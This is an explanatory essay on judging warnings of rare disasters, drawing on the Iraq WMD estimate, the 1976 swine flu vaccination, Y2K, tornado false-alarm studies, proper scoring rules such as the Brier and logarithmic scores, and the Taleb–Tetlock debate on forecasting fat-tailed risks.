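Clarke adds another test in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. A person with a sound warning gives their data to other experts and asks them to prove the warning wrong.

Most of the factors about decision-makers and issues help predict whether people will ignore a warning, not whether it is true, because an imaginary danger can also be complex, unprecedented and nobody's responsibility. The warner's expertise, the data and the critics' failure to find a mistake are better evidence that a warning is true. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, explains that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for combining the factors and rely on an analyst's judgement.

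People can therefore reach different answers even in a case the book uses. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission evidence six times that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, and he was right. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, applied the factors to his warning. The reviewer scored Markopolos himself high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low. He concluded that the factors would have led him to give the warning fairly low priority.

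Preferring people who have never predicted a disaster before is also questionable. It would count against Marwan and the German officer, who had given earlier warnings that no attack followed, and against the climate scientist James Hansen, one of Clarke's main examples. Hansen had already been right about global warming when he warned of a much faster rise in sea level than most experts expected. Based on that second warning, Clarke said in 2017 that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. It is now rising by about half a centimetre a year. To reach even 6 metres by 2075, it would have to rise more than twenty times as fast, on average, from now on. Hansen passes most of the other tests, so his forecast will be a useful check on them.

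### The warnings nobody remembers

The main objection to all these lessons is that writers chose the cases because a disaster happened. A reader responding to Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic collapse in each. A few would be right, but nobody should call him a genius. Bayesian Investor makes the same complaint about the book's expert who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. Thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with some company, and their correct warnings look much like their mistaken ones.

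Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings, of which 20 prove right. All 20 come from data-driven experts whom officials ignored, but so do 490 of the 980 that prove wrong. Someone who studies only the disasters will find an ignored, data-driven expert who warned of each one. But such experts are only twice as common behind right warnings as behind wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. Knowing that a warning came from one therefore raises the probability that it is right from 2% to about 4% (20 of 510). That may justify a cheap precaution, but it is far from the certainty that someone might infer from the disasters alone.

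Grabo makes this mistake when she says that, in warning failures, the minority has more often than not been right. In a failure the prevailing view was wrong by definition, so anyone who was right was probably in the minority. A former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the same mistake in the foreword to *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), writing that accurate warnings have mostly come from minorities. To know whether minorities deserve more weight, we would also need to count how often they predicted an attack that never came.

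Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened, makes the problem worse. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had supposedly ended and asked them to judge how likely that ending had been, as if they did not know it. They still gave it a higher probability than people who were not told an ending. Grabo points out that investigators also have another advantage over the original analysts, because they can use documents that nobody had time to read or translate during the crisis.

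To answer the objection, researchers would need a register of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known. Each entry would record the event, a deadline, a probability, the evidence and the traits that Clarke and Eddy consider important. It would also record what anyone did in response, since a precaution may prevent the event. Researchers could then compare true warnings with false ones, and warnings that officials heeded with those they ignored. Davis writes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard even of successful warnings.

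The register would have to be large. If 4% of the warnings with a trait came true and 2% of those without it, researchers would need about 1,100 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn something sooner from matched cases, such as the Israeli alarms of May and October 1973, or the Russian build-ups of 2021 and 2022. Another comparison comes from Japan, where many people warned that the coastal defences took no account of a huge tsunami in 869, and at least one of them persuaded the operators of a nuclear site to protect it. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find in Clarke and Eddy's account was that the successful warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder, than the others.

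## Why are warnings that prove wrong believed?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies warned that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found almost none of this. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. In both cases, capable people believed the warning partly because they remembered an earlier disaster.

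### Iraq's weapons, 2002

Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in September 2002, during the debate over going to war. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, US intelligence agencies had never before devoted such an estimate to Iraq's weapons programmes. They finished this one by 1 October.

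The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) state that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The Council thought Iraq had probably stocked 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, though it admitted in the same sentence that it had "little specific information" about the stockpile. It gave even odds that Iraq's biological programme included smallpox.

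The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, compares the estimate with what the Iraq Survey Group learned when it searched the country after the invasion.

| Judgement in October 2002 | Main evidence | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Attempts to buy aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
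| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them | For the factories, almost entirely one informant | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons | Past use, missing stocks and purchases of chemicals that also had civilian uses | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |

Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear programme, and the Air Force thought Iraq's small new drone was mainly for reconnaissance, not for spraying germs. But the key judgements record no dissent about the chemical and biological stockpiles, and even the State Department's analysts believed Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort.

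The nuclear judgement depended mostly on the tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's specialists in conventional weapons called them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

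When the CIA briefed senior officials, it stressed that everyone agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. This mattered less than the likelihood ratio, which should have stayed low because the tubes also matched a known rocket.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Ignoring the denial was perhaps reasonable, since a government would deny a nuclear programme whether or not it had one. But analysts went further and took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something. The Commission thought it reasonable to start by supposing that Iraq had kept some weapons, but objected that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had none.

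### The lesson of 1991

In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large hidden programme that had been much closer to success. The National Intelligence Council later observed that in 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

The agencies were right to learn something from that mistake. Suppose a search would find nothing 80% of the time if Iraq was hiding a programme, and every time if it had none. A failed search then multiplies the odds of a programme by 0.8. After 1991, an analyst might have raised the 80% to 95%, so that a failed search would hardly have reassured her. But a failed search could never have made a programme *more* likely. For most of the 1990s, the agencies did not treat failed searches as evidence of a programme. As late as December 2000,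 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its programme, although inspectors had been gone for two years.

The 1990 miss made analysts more willing to risk a false alarm, much as the attack on the Stark may have influenced the crew of the Vincennes. The mistaken warning about Iraq then became the error that others wanted to avoid, which was one reason many Europeans doubted the warnings about Ukraine in 2022.

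### One informant, many reports

Nearly all the information about the mobile biological factories came from a single Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Commission also points out that the President's daily intelligence briefing could make weak evidence look strong, because a series of reports on one topic seems to confirm a claim even when they all come from the same source.

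Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the factories exist. If a report is three times as likely when they exist as when they don't, it raises this chance to 43%. Five such reports from independent sources would raise it to 98%, but if one man is behind all five, it is still about 43%. An official who doesn't know this will count one sign five times, whereas the analyst in the previous section wrongly dismissed five independent signs of war one at a time.

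Some intelligence officers came to doubt Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes one officer's account of warning the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone. Tenet reportedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted, though he told the Commission that he did not remember any such warning. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. His speech also included claims from another informant, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The agencies had no uniform rule for withdrawing a report when its source turned out to be lying.

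### Caveats that disappeared

The classified estimate begins with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". Three days after finishing it, the agencies issued a public version, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which drops "We judge that" and states the claim as fact. It also leaves out, at the corresponding point, the Council's admission that it lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

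British officials did something similar. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, quotes Lord Butler's 2004 review, which found signs that analysts had estimated Iraq's capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" without always saying so. According to PBS (2004), Butler also thought the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002 might have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than the government had.

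People still disagree about whether politicians pressed for these conclusions. The WMD Commission found no evidence that they did, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing a judgement under pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. A year earlier, Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had argued that the sudden change in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

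The tubes explain some of the change, because nobody knew about them before 2001, but they had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The analysts' denials that they bent their judgements are also weak evidence, since few people would admit to it and some may not have noticed doing it. Carnegie quotes one analyst who said the Energy Department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the nuclear claim. That would explain why the department accepted the claim even though it rejected the main evidence for it, the tubes.

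### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February a laboratory at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from him and three others. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that doctors eventually confirmed 13 cases and that blood tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus.

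Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Flu viruses had also changed in a similar way in 1957 and 1968, and a pandemic had followed each time. But by March investigators had found no human-to-human cases outside Fort Dix. Even on the base, nearly all the new infections came from an ordinary strain.

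On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee agreed that the country should make a vaccine and plan how to give it. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a number at the meeting. Over the next five days the warning became much stronger, without any new evidence.

| Date | Who | The warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, in private | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic, and probably not a severe one |
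| 13 March | CDC director David Sencer, in a memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, from a virus related to the one in 1918 |
| 15 March | Health secretary David Mathews, in a note to the budget director | The 1918 virus will return and kill a million Americans |

Mathews had asked for the probability, and an official told him it was "unknown". He reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that no politician could later tell voters he had let them die because the chance was only 2% or 5%. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some experts may have had in mind one small probability that a pandemic would occur and another that it would be severe. If both were 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 would be 1 in 2,500.

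President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were a coincidence. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die every day, so a few were bound to die within hours of a vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have explained this before the vaccinations began.

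In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. The state's immunisation officer passed this on to the CDC, where the doctor who took the call showed no interest in a single case. This time the warning was right. More cases soon appeared, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Following Vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger et al., 1979) put the added risk at just under 1 in 100,000, or about 400 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death for every two million people vaccinated, or about 20 in all. That autumn, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

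### Was the decision wrong or only unlucky?

A rough calculation suggests Ford had good reason to order the vaccine. The absence of a pandemic doesn't show that he was wrong, since most of the committee had thought one unlikely.

The 1968 pandemic killed about 34,000 Americans, by the usual estimate of the time. A 2% chance of another like it means 680 expected deaths, and a 20% chance means 6,800. If vaccinating the whole country would have prevented half of these, the $135 million would have saved between 340 and 3,400 lives on average, at a cost of about $400,000 to $40,000 each. Even $400,000 is only a little over $2 million in today's money, and American regulators now value preventing a death at more than $10 million. This estimate ignores the extra costs of running the programme, which would raise the cost per life saved, and the chance of a disaster like 1918, which would lower it.

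By October, though, there was more evidence. The southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. Suppose that a real pandemic had only a 10% chance of staying hidden for so long. The probability of one then falls from 20% to 2.4%, or from 2% to 0.2%. At 0.2%, vaccinating everyone would save 34 lives on average, while the side effects, which nobody yet knew about, would kill about 100 people. At 2.4% it would still save about 400. (Some experts feared that the virus was spreading without causing symptoms, in which case the quiet months meant less.)

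So it may still have been reasonable to go ahead. The mistake was deciding in March without settling what evidence would change the plan. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had asked when the government should stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting. They thought it was too dangerous because air travellers would spread the virus across the country faster than people could develop immunity. Neustadt and Fineberg nevertheless think Sencer could have made mass vaccination conditional on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials told them they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of swine flu reappearing.

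### Counting caution twice

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe a similar habit among agencies that regulate health risks. If one set of assumptions implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another implies 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate. The exaggeration grows when an estimate has several parts. An analyst who multiplies four uncertain quantities, and sets each at three times her best guess to be safe, gets a risk 81 times as high as her best guesses imply.

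The cost-loss rule already builds in caution, because it sets a low threshold for action, such as 1%, when the possible loss is large. If an analyst believes the probability is 0.2% but reports 2% to be safe, the official will spend money on a risk that is below even that threshold. The analyst should report 0.2% and say separately how bad the event would be.

Some of the swine flu experts treated false alarms as harmless. Reuel Stallones, a committee member, later explained the decision with a table of four outcomes. In his view, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. If a false alarm did no harm, any probability above zero would justify vaccinating everyone. The Guillain-Barré cases showed that a false alarm could do harm, and this one also took money and staff away from other diseases.

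Fear of blame pushed in the same direction. One official imagined what people would say if the CDC made a vaccine, left it in the refrigerator and then watched a pandemic kill people. After Sencer had put his recommendation in writing, one of Ford's advisers called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president refused. The contributor to The Cipher Brief quoted in the last section thought officials had more to fear from acting on a false warning than from ignoring a true one. Both views can be right. Officials who ignore a vague warning can share the blame, but a president who rejects a written recommendation from his own health department can't. (Sencer did not escape blame for the false alarm either, and the next administration replaced him in 1977.)

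The experts also had something to gain. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist most convinced that a pandemic was coming, saw a "splendid opportunity" to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Stallones told them he had wanted to "strike a blow for epidemiology", which had less prestige than molecular biology. Neither man was being dishonest, but people have less reason to look for faults in a warning that brings their field attention. This is why some sceptics ask about the motives of those who warn about AI. A motive cannot show that a warning is false, but it is a reason to have someone outside the field check the argument, as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended.

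### The year-2000 problem

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Common estimates of worldwide spending on repairs ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. The failures that followed were mostly minor, though a few were serious. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours, and a laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

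The smooth running of repaired systems on 1 January 2000 was only weak evidence that the danger had been imaginary, though many people drew that conclusion. A dangerous system that engineers had repaired properly would have had perhaps a 95% chance of working normally that day, and a system that had never been in danger would have had nearly a 100% chance. Normal operation was therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the sceptics were right.

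Unrepaired systems are much better evidence. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done much less repair work also had few serious problems. He thought fixing many systems only after they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders of the repairs reply that countries such as Italy and Russia depended less on computers, and that those who started late could use what others had learned. Someone who did nothing might also have been running software that the manufacturer had already corrected.

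A fairer comparison would use two copies of the same program, one repaired and one not, with their clocks set forward to 2000. Many organisations ran such tests before 2000 and found real faults. Repairing them was clearly worthwhile where a failure could have stopped a hospital or a payment system. But a test on one program can't show whether thousands of faults would together have caused the general collapse that some people predicted. The experience of the unprepared countries suggests that they would not have.

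### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Officials often worry that people who have heard many false alarms will ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on this, because the United States issues thousands and about three-quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios (the share of recent warnings that no tornado followed). After adjusting for tornado strength and other differences, they found that a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Longer warning times reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by issuing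 more warnings or fewer.

The study measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Places with many false alarms may have poorer radar coverage or weather that is harder to forecast, which could make their true warnings worse as well.

Surveys of individuals give a less consistent picture. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people who had recently been under a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but they did not know that their counties had more. Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether they would take shelter. People who thought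 false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. If residents can't tell how often their local warnings are wrong, loss of trust alone seems unlikely to explain the extra deaths.

Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied South Carolina residents whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in one summer, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time, even though evacuating for a hurricane is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement.

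*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that varied in how often it was wrong. They trusted and followed the advice less when it produced many false alarms, but a modest reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Telling them the probability of freezing along with the advice did more to improve their decisions.

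## How can forecasts of rare events be scored?

People in the icy-road experiment made better decisions when they saw a probability along with the advice. But a probability helps only if the forecaster is accurate, and nobody can judge that from one night's weather. Checking calibration over many forecasts helps, but a well-calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 of those forecasts comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the others about 0.5%, and one of the five wins. Her forecasts are much more useful, even though her calibration is worse because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true.

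A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A good one rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

The logarithmic score depends on the probability she gave to whatever actually happened:

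−ln(p) if the event happened, or −ln(1 − p) if it did not

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability she believes. Other measures can reward dishonesty or carelessness. If a contest counted only how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%, someone who thought a disaster had a 10% chance would lose nothing by saying 0%.

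Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, use this figure because it is close to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009. The table shows how much each forecaster loses, on average, compared with one who correctly says 0.1%.

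| Forecast | Average loss in Brier score | Average loss in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

The Brier score barely penalizes a tenfold error in the probability of a rare disaster, because 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who calls the disaster impossible will get a better score on average than one who says 1%. The logarithmic score responds more to the ratio between the two probabilities, and Serafini and colleagues suggest that it may be the better choice where overconfidence could lead to deaths. But a few surprises can decide the whole ranking of forecasters under the logarithmic score.

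Neither rule can make up for a lack of events. In 100 independent questions like this one, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens at all:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

If none of the events happens, whoever gave the lowest probabilities wins under both rules. If each of 100 events had a true chance of 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened, and a forecaster who said 0.1% would then beat one who correctly said 1%. Contests can make this worse by rewarding only the winner. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was correct.

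### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court went further and convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The court sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

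Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why forecasters shouldn't be judged only on the disasters that happened. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 1% chance of a serious flood next year, and ten of them flood. One forecaster gave every town 1%, and an alarmist gave every town 90%. In the ten flooded towns, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the other forecaster 0.98, where lower is better. Over all 1,000 towns, the alarmist scores 0.80 and the other forecaster 0.01.

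This can happen even to a skilled forecaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable. One forecaster used all the available information. An "extremist" used the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast, more than enough to move an average outcome into the top 5%. The extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64), but it was smaller in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). When the outcomes were easier to predict, the skilled forecaster had the smaller error even in the extreme cases, so the problem is worst for the events that people understand least.

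After a disaster, a forecaster who always predicted disaster will look better than one who reported honest probabilities. The same problem affects any list of ignored experts who turned out to be right, such as Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras. Reviewers can avoid it by selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can collect every occasion on which someone gave an event a 20% chance and count how many of those events happened. Collecting only the disasters and checking who gave them the highest probability is not a fair test.

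Someone who cares mostly about extreme events can also use a weighted scoring rule. One version adds up the Brier scores for yes-or-no forecasts of whether the outcome will exceed each level above a chosen threshold. The total still includes cases in which nothing extreme happened, so the extremist does about thirty times worse than the skilled forecaster. In several of the simulations, though, the weighted rules were no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at identifying the right forecast.

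### What earthquake forecasters do

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, compares how well models forecast future earthquakes. Organisers divide a region into a grid. Each cell might cover a tenth of a degree of latitude and longitude, a narrow band of magnitudes and a period of five years. Forecasters state in advance how many earthquakes they expect in each cell, which gives a probability of at least one. When the period ends, the organisers can score every cell, including the thousands where nothing happened, so a model that predicted disaster everywhere would do very badly.

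The choice of scoring rule still matters. Some CSEP experiments used a gambling score, which treats forecasts as bets between models and gives the losers' stakes to the winners. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more models compete, or when each model is scored against a common reference model. If the true chance is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of 0% gets a better average score than a forecast of 0.1%. The score rewards forecasts for being below a reference forecast that is too high, even when they are too low.

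Serafini and colleagues also recommend declaring a winner only when the difference in scores is too large to be chance. In one of their examples, one model gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% probability of an earthquake, and the other gives each cell a third of that. An analyst should prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the most likely number is about ten, and the chance of more than 12 is only about one in five. So even with 10,000 cells, an analyst usually can't pick a winner between two forecasts that differ by a factor of three.

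### How accurate are analysts and superforecasters?

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the unit's 15 analysts put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit later recorded what had happened.

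The analysts did well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they were too vague to have a clear outcome, but including them would have raised the average only to 0.090.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. The national security officials in the survey described earlier were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are more cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

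Correcting underconfidence can turn a forecast of a small risk into a forecast of no risk. Mandel and Barnes found a formula that made the forecasts more extreme and reduced their typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 4. It changes a forecast of 10% to about 0.8%. But the analysts' scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so when Mandel and Barnes adapted the correction to that scale, every 10% became 0%. The Brier score is almost the same for 0.8% and 0%, but an official who should act on any risk above 0.5% would act on the first forecast and not on the second.

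Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in *Judging political judgment*, a comment on the study, that many of the questions were easy. More than half the forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, and 96% covered less than a year. They also noted that the Brier score penalizes missed disasters and false alarms equally. They wrote that analysts who were wrong only once, but "missed World War III", should not expect public acclaim.

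Tetlock and Mellers led the team that won a series of forecasting tournaments run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team identified its most accurate volunteers, called them superforecasters, and had them work in groups. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the team's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included an official control group and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. These figures come from the winners, but IARPA oversaw the scoring and published the data.

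In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournaments to match the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and it hurt the accuracy of superforecasters' forecasts the most. The losses did not depend on very high or very low probabilities, so they show that people can usefully distinguish 60% from 70%, but not that anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

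Almost none of this evidence concerns rare catastrophes. The Canadian analysts could not give a probability between 0 and 10%. IARPA chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a "yes", because nearly everyone would answer easier ones correctly. Tetlock and colleagues' example of an easier question is whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. They admit that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters would work for extreme risks, and they expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

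### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks this kind of forecasting is useless for managing catastrophic risk. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called it a "masquerade". They objected that tournament forecasters predict whether an event will pass some threshold, while the harm depends on how far past the threshold it goes.

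Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a Pareto distribution, one of the slowly falling curves of extreme value theory. Among events larger than K, the share that are also larger than x is

(K/x)^α

The exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. (It equals 1/ξ in the earlier formula for floods and epidemics.) If α is greater than 1, the average size of the events beyond K is

αK / (α − 1)

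This is 2K when the exponent is 2 and 11K when it is 1.1. Two dangers might each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people next year.

| | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 1 million deaths | 1% | 1% |
| Average deaths if that happens | 2 million | 11 million |
| Expected deaths from such events | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| Chance of more than 10 million deaths | 0.01% | 0.08% |

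A forecaster who gave both dangers a 1% chance would answer the tournament's question perfectly, but the second danger justifies more than five times as much spending on protection. If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. Taleb and colleagues cite an estimate below 1 for pandemics. A pandemic can't kill more people than exist, so the true average must be finite, but it depends mainly on the largest pandemics, for which there are hardly any data. They calculate that even with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell-shaped curve. They recommend studying the shape of the tail and taking precautions early.

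Tetlock and colleagues reply that they set out to help analysts answer questions whose outcomes would soon be known, not to measure such tails. They see the two programmes as complementary, and explain why using the trade-off between hits and false alarms that the first section applied to the informant's warnings. Better forecasters can catch more threats for the same number of false alarms. In a hypothetical example based roughly on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of all events have a false alarm rate of 16%, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. In their view, Taleb's programme is about setting the threshold for a warning low enough to avoid missing a catastrophe, even if that means a great many false alarms.

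They also argue that Taleb cannot avoid probabilities. His side takes precautions only against real systemic risks and dismisses "frivolous" ones, but somebody has to decide which are which. If every story about the end of the world justified action, however improbable it was, campaigners could stop any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reject the compromise. They say that predicting the chance of passing the threshold K well gives no information about the expected harm beyond it. A change in the distribution may make events beyond K rarer but so much larger that the expected harm rises. They think the language of false alarms suits medicine but not insurance, and they doubt that changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help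 anyone. They also ask why superforecasters have not become rich by betting if they are so good.

Taleb is right that the chance of passing a threshold K does not determine the expected harm, since the cost-loss rule also depends on the size of the loss. But "no information" is too strong, because Taleb and colleagues' formula implies that the expected harm beyond K is at least K multiplied by the chance of passing it. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early signs had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Unless those signs also suggested a milder pandemic, the expected harm would have risen tenfold. Some questions also have only two possible outcomes. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb accepts this for the winner of an election or a patient's survival, though not for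 an epidemic.

Asking about several thresholds would partly solve this problem. In the table, the chance of more than 10 million deaths is eight times as high for the second danger, so a forecaster who answered both questions would show how severe she expected the worst cases to be. Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of extreme risks would need full distributions of outcomes and a scoring rule that heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss tiny probabilities, such as the logarithmic score.

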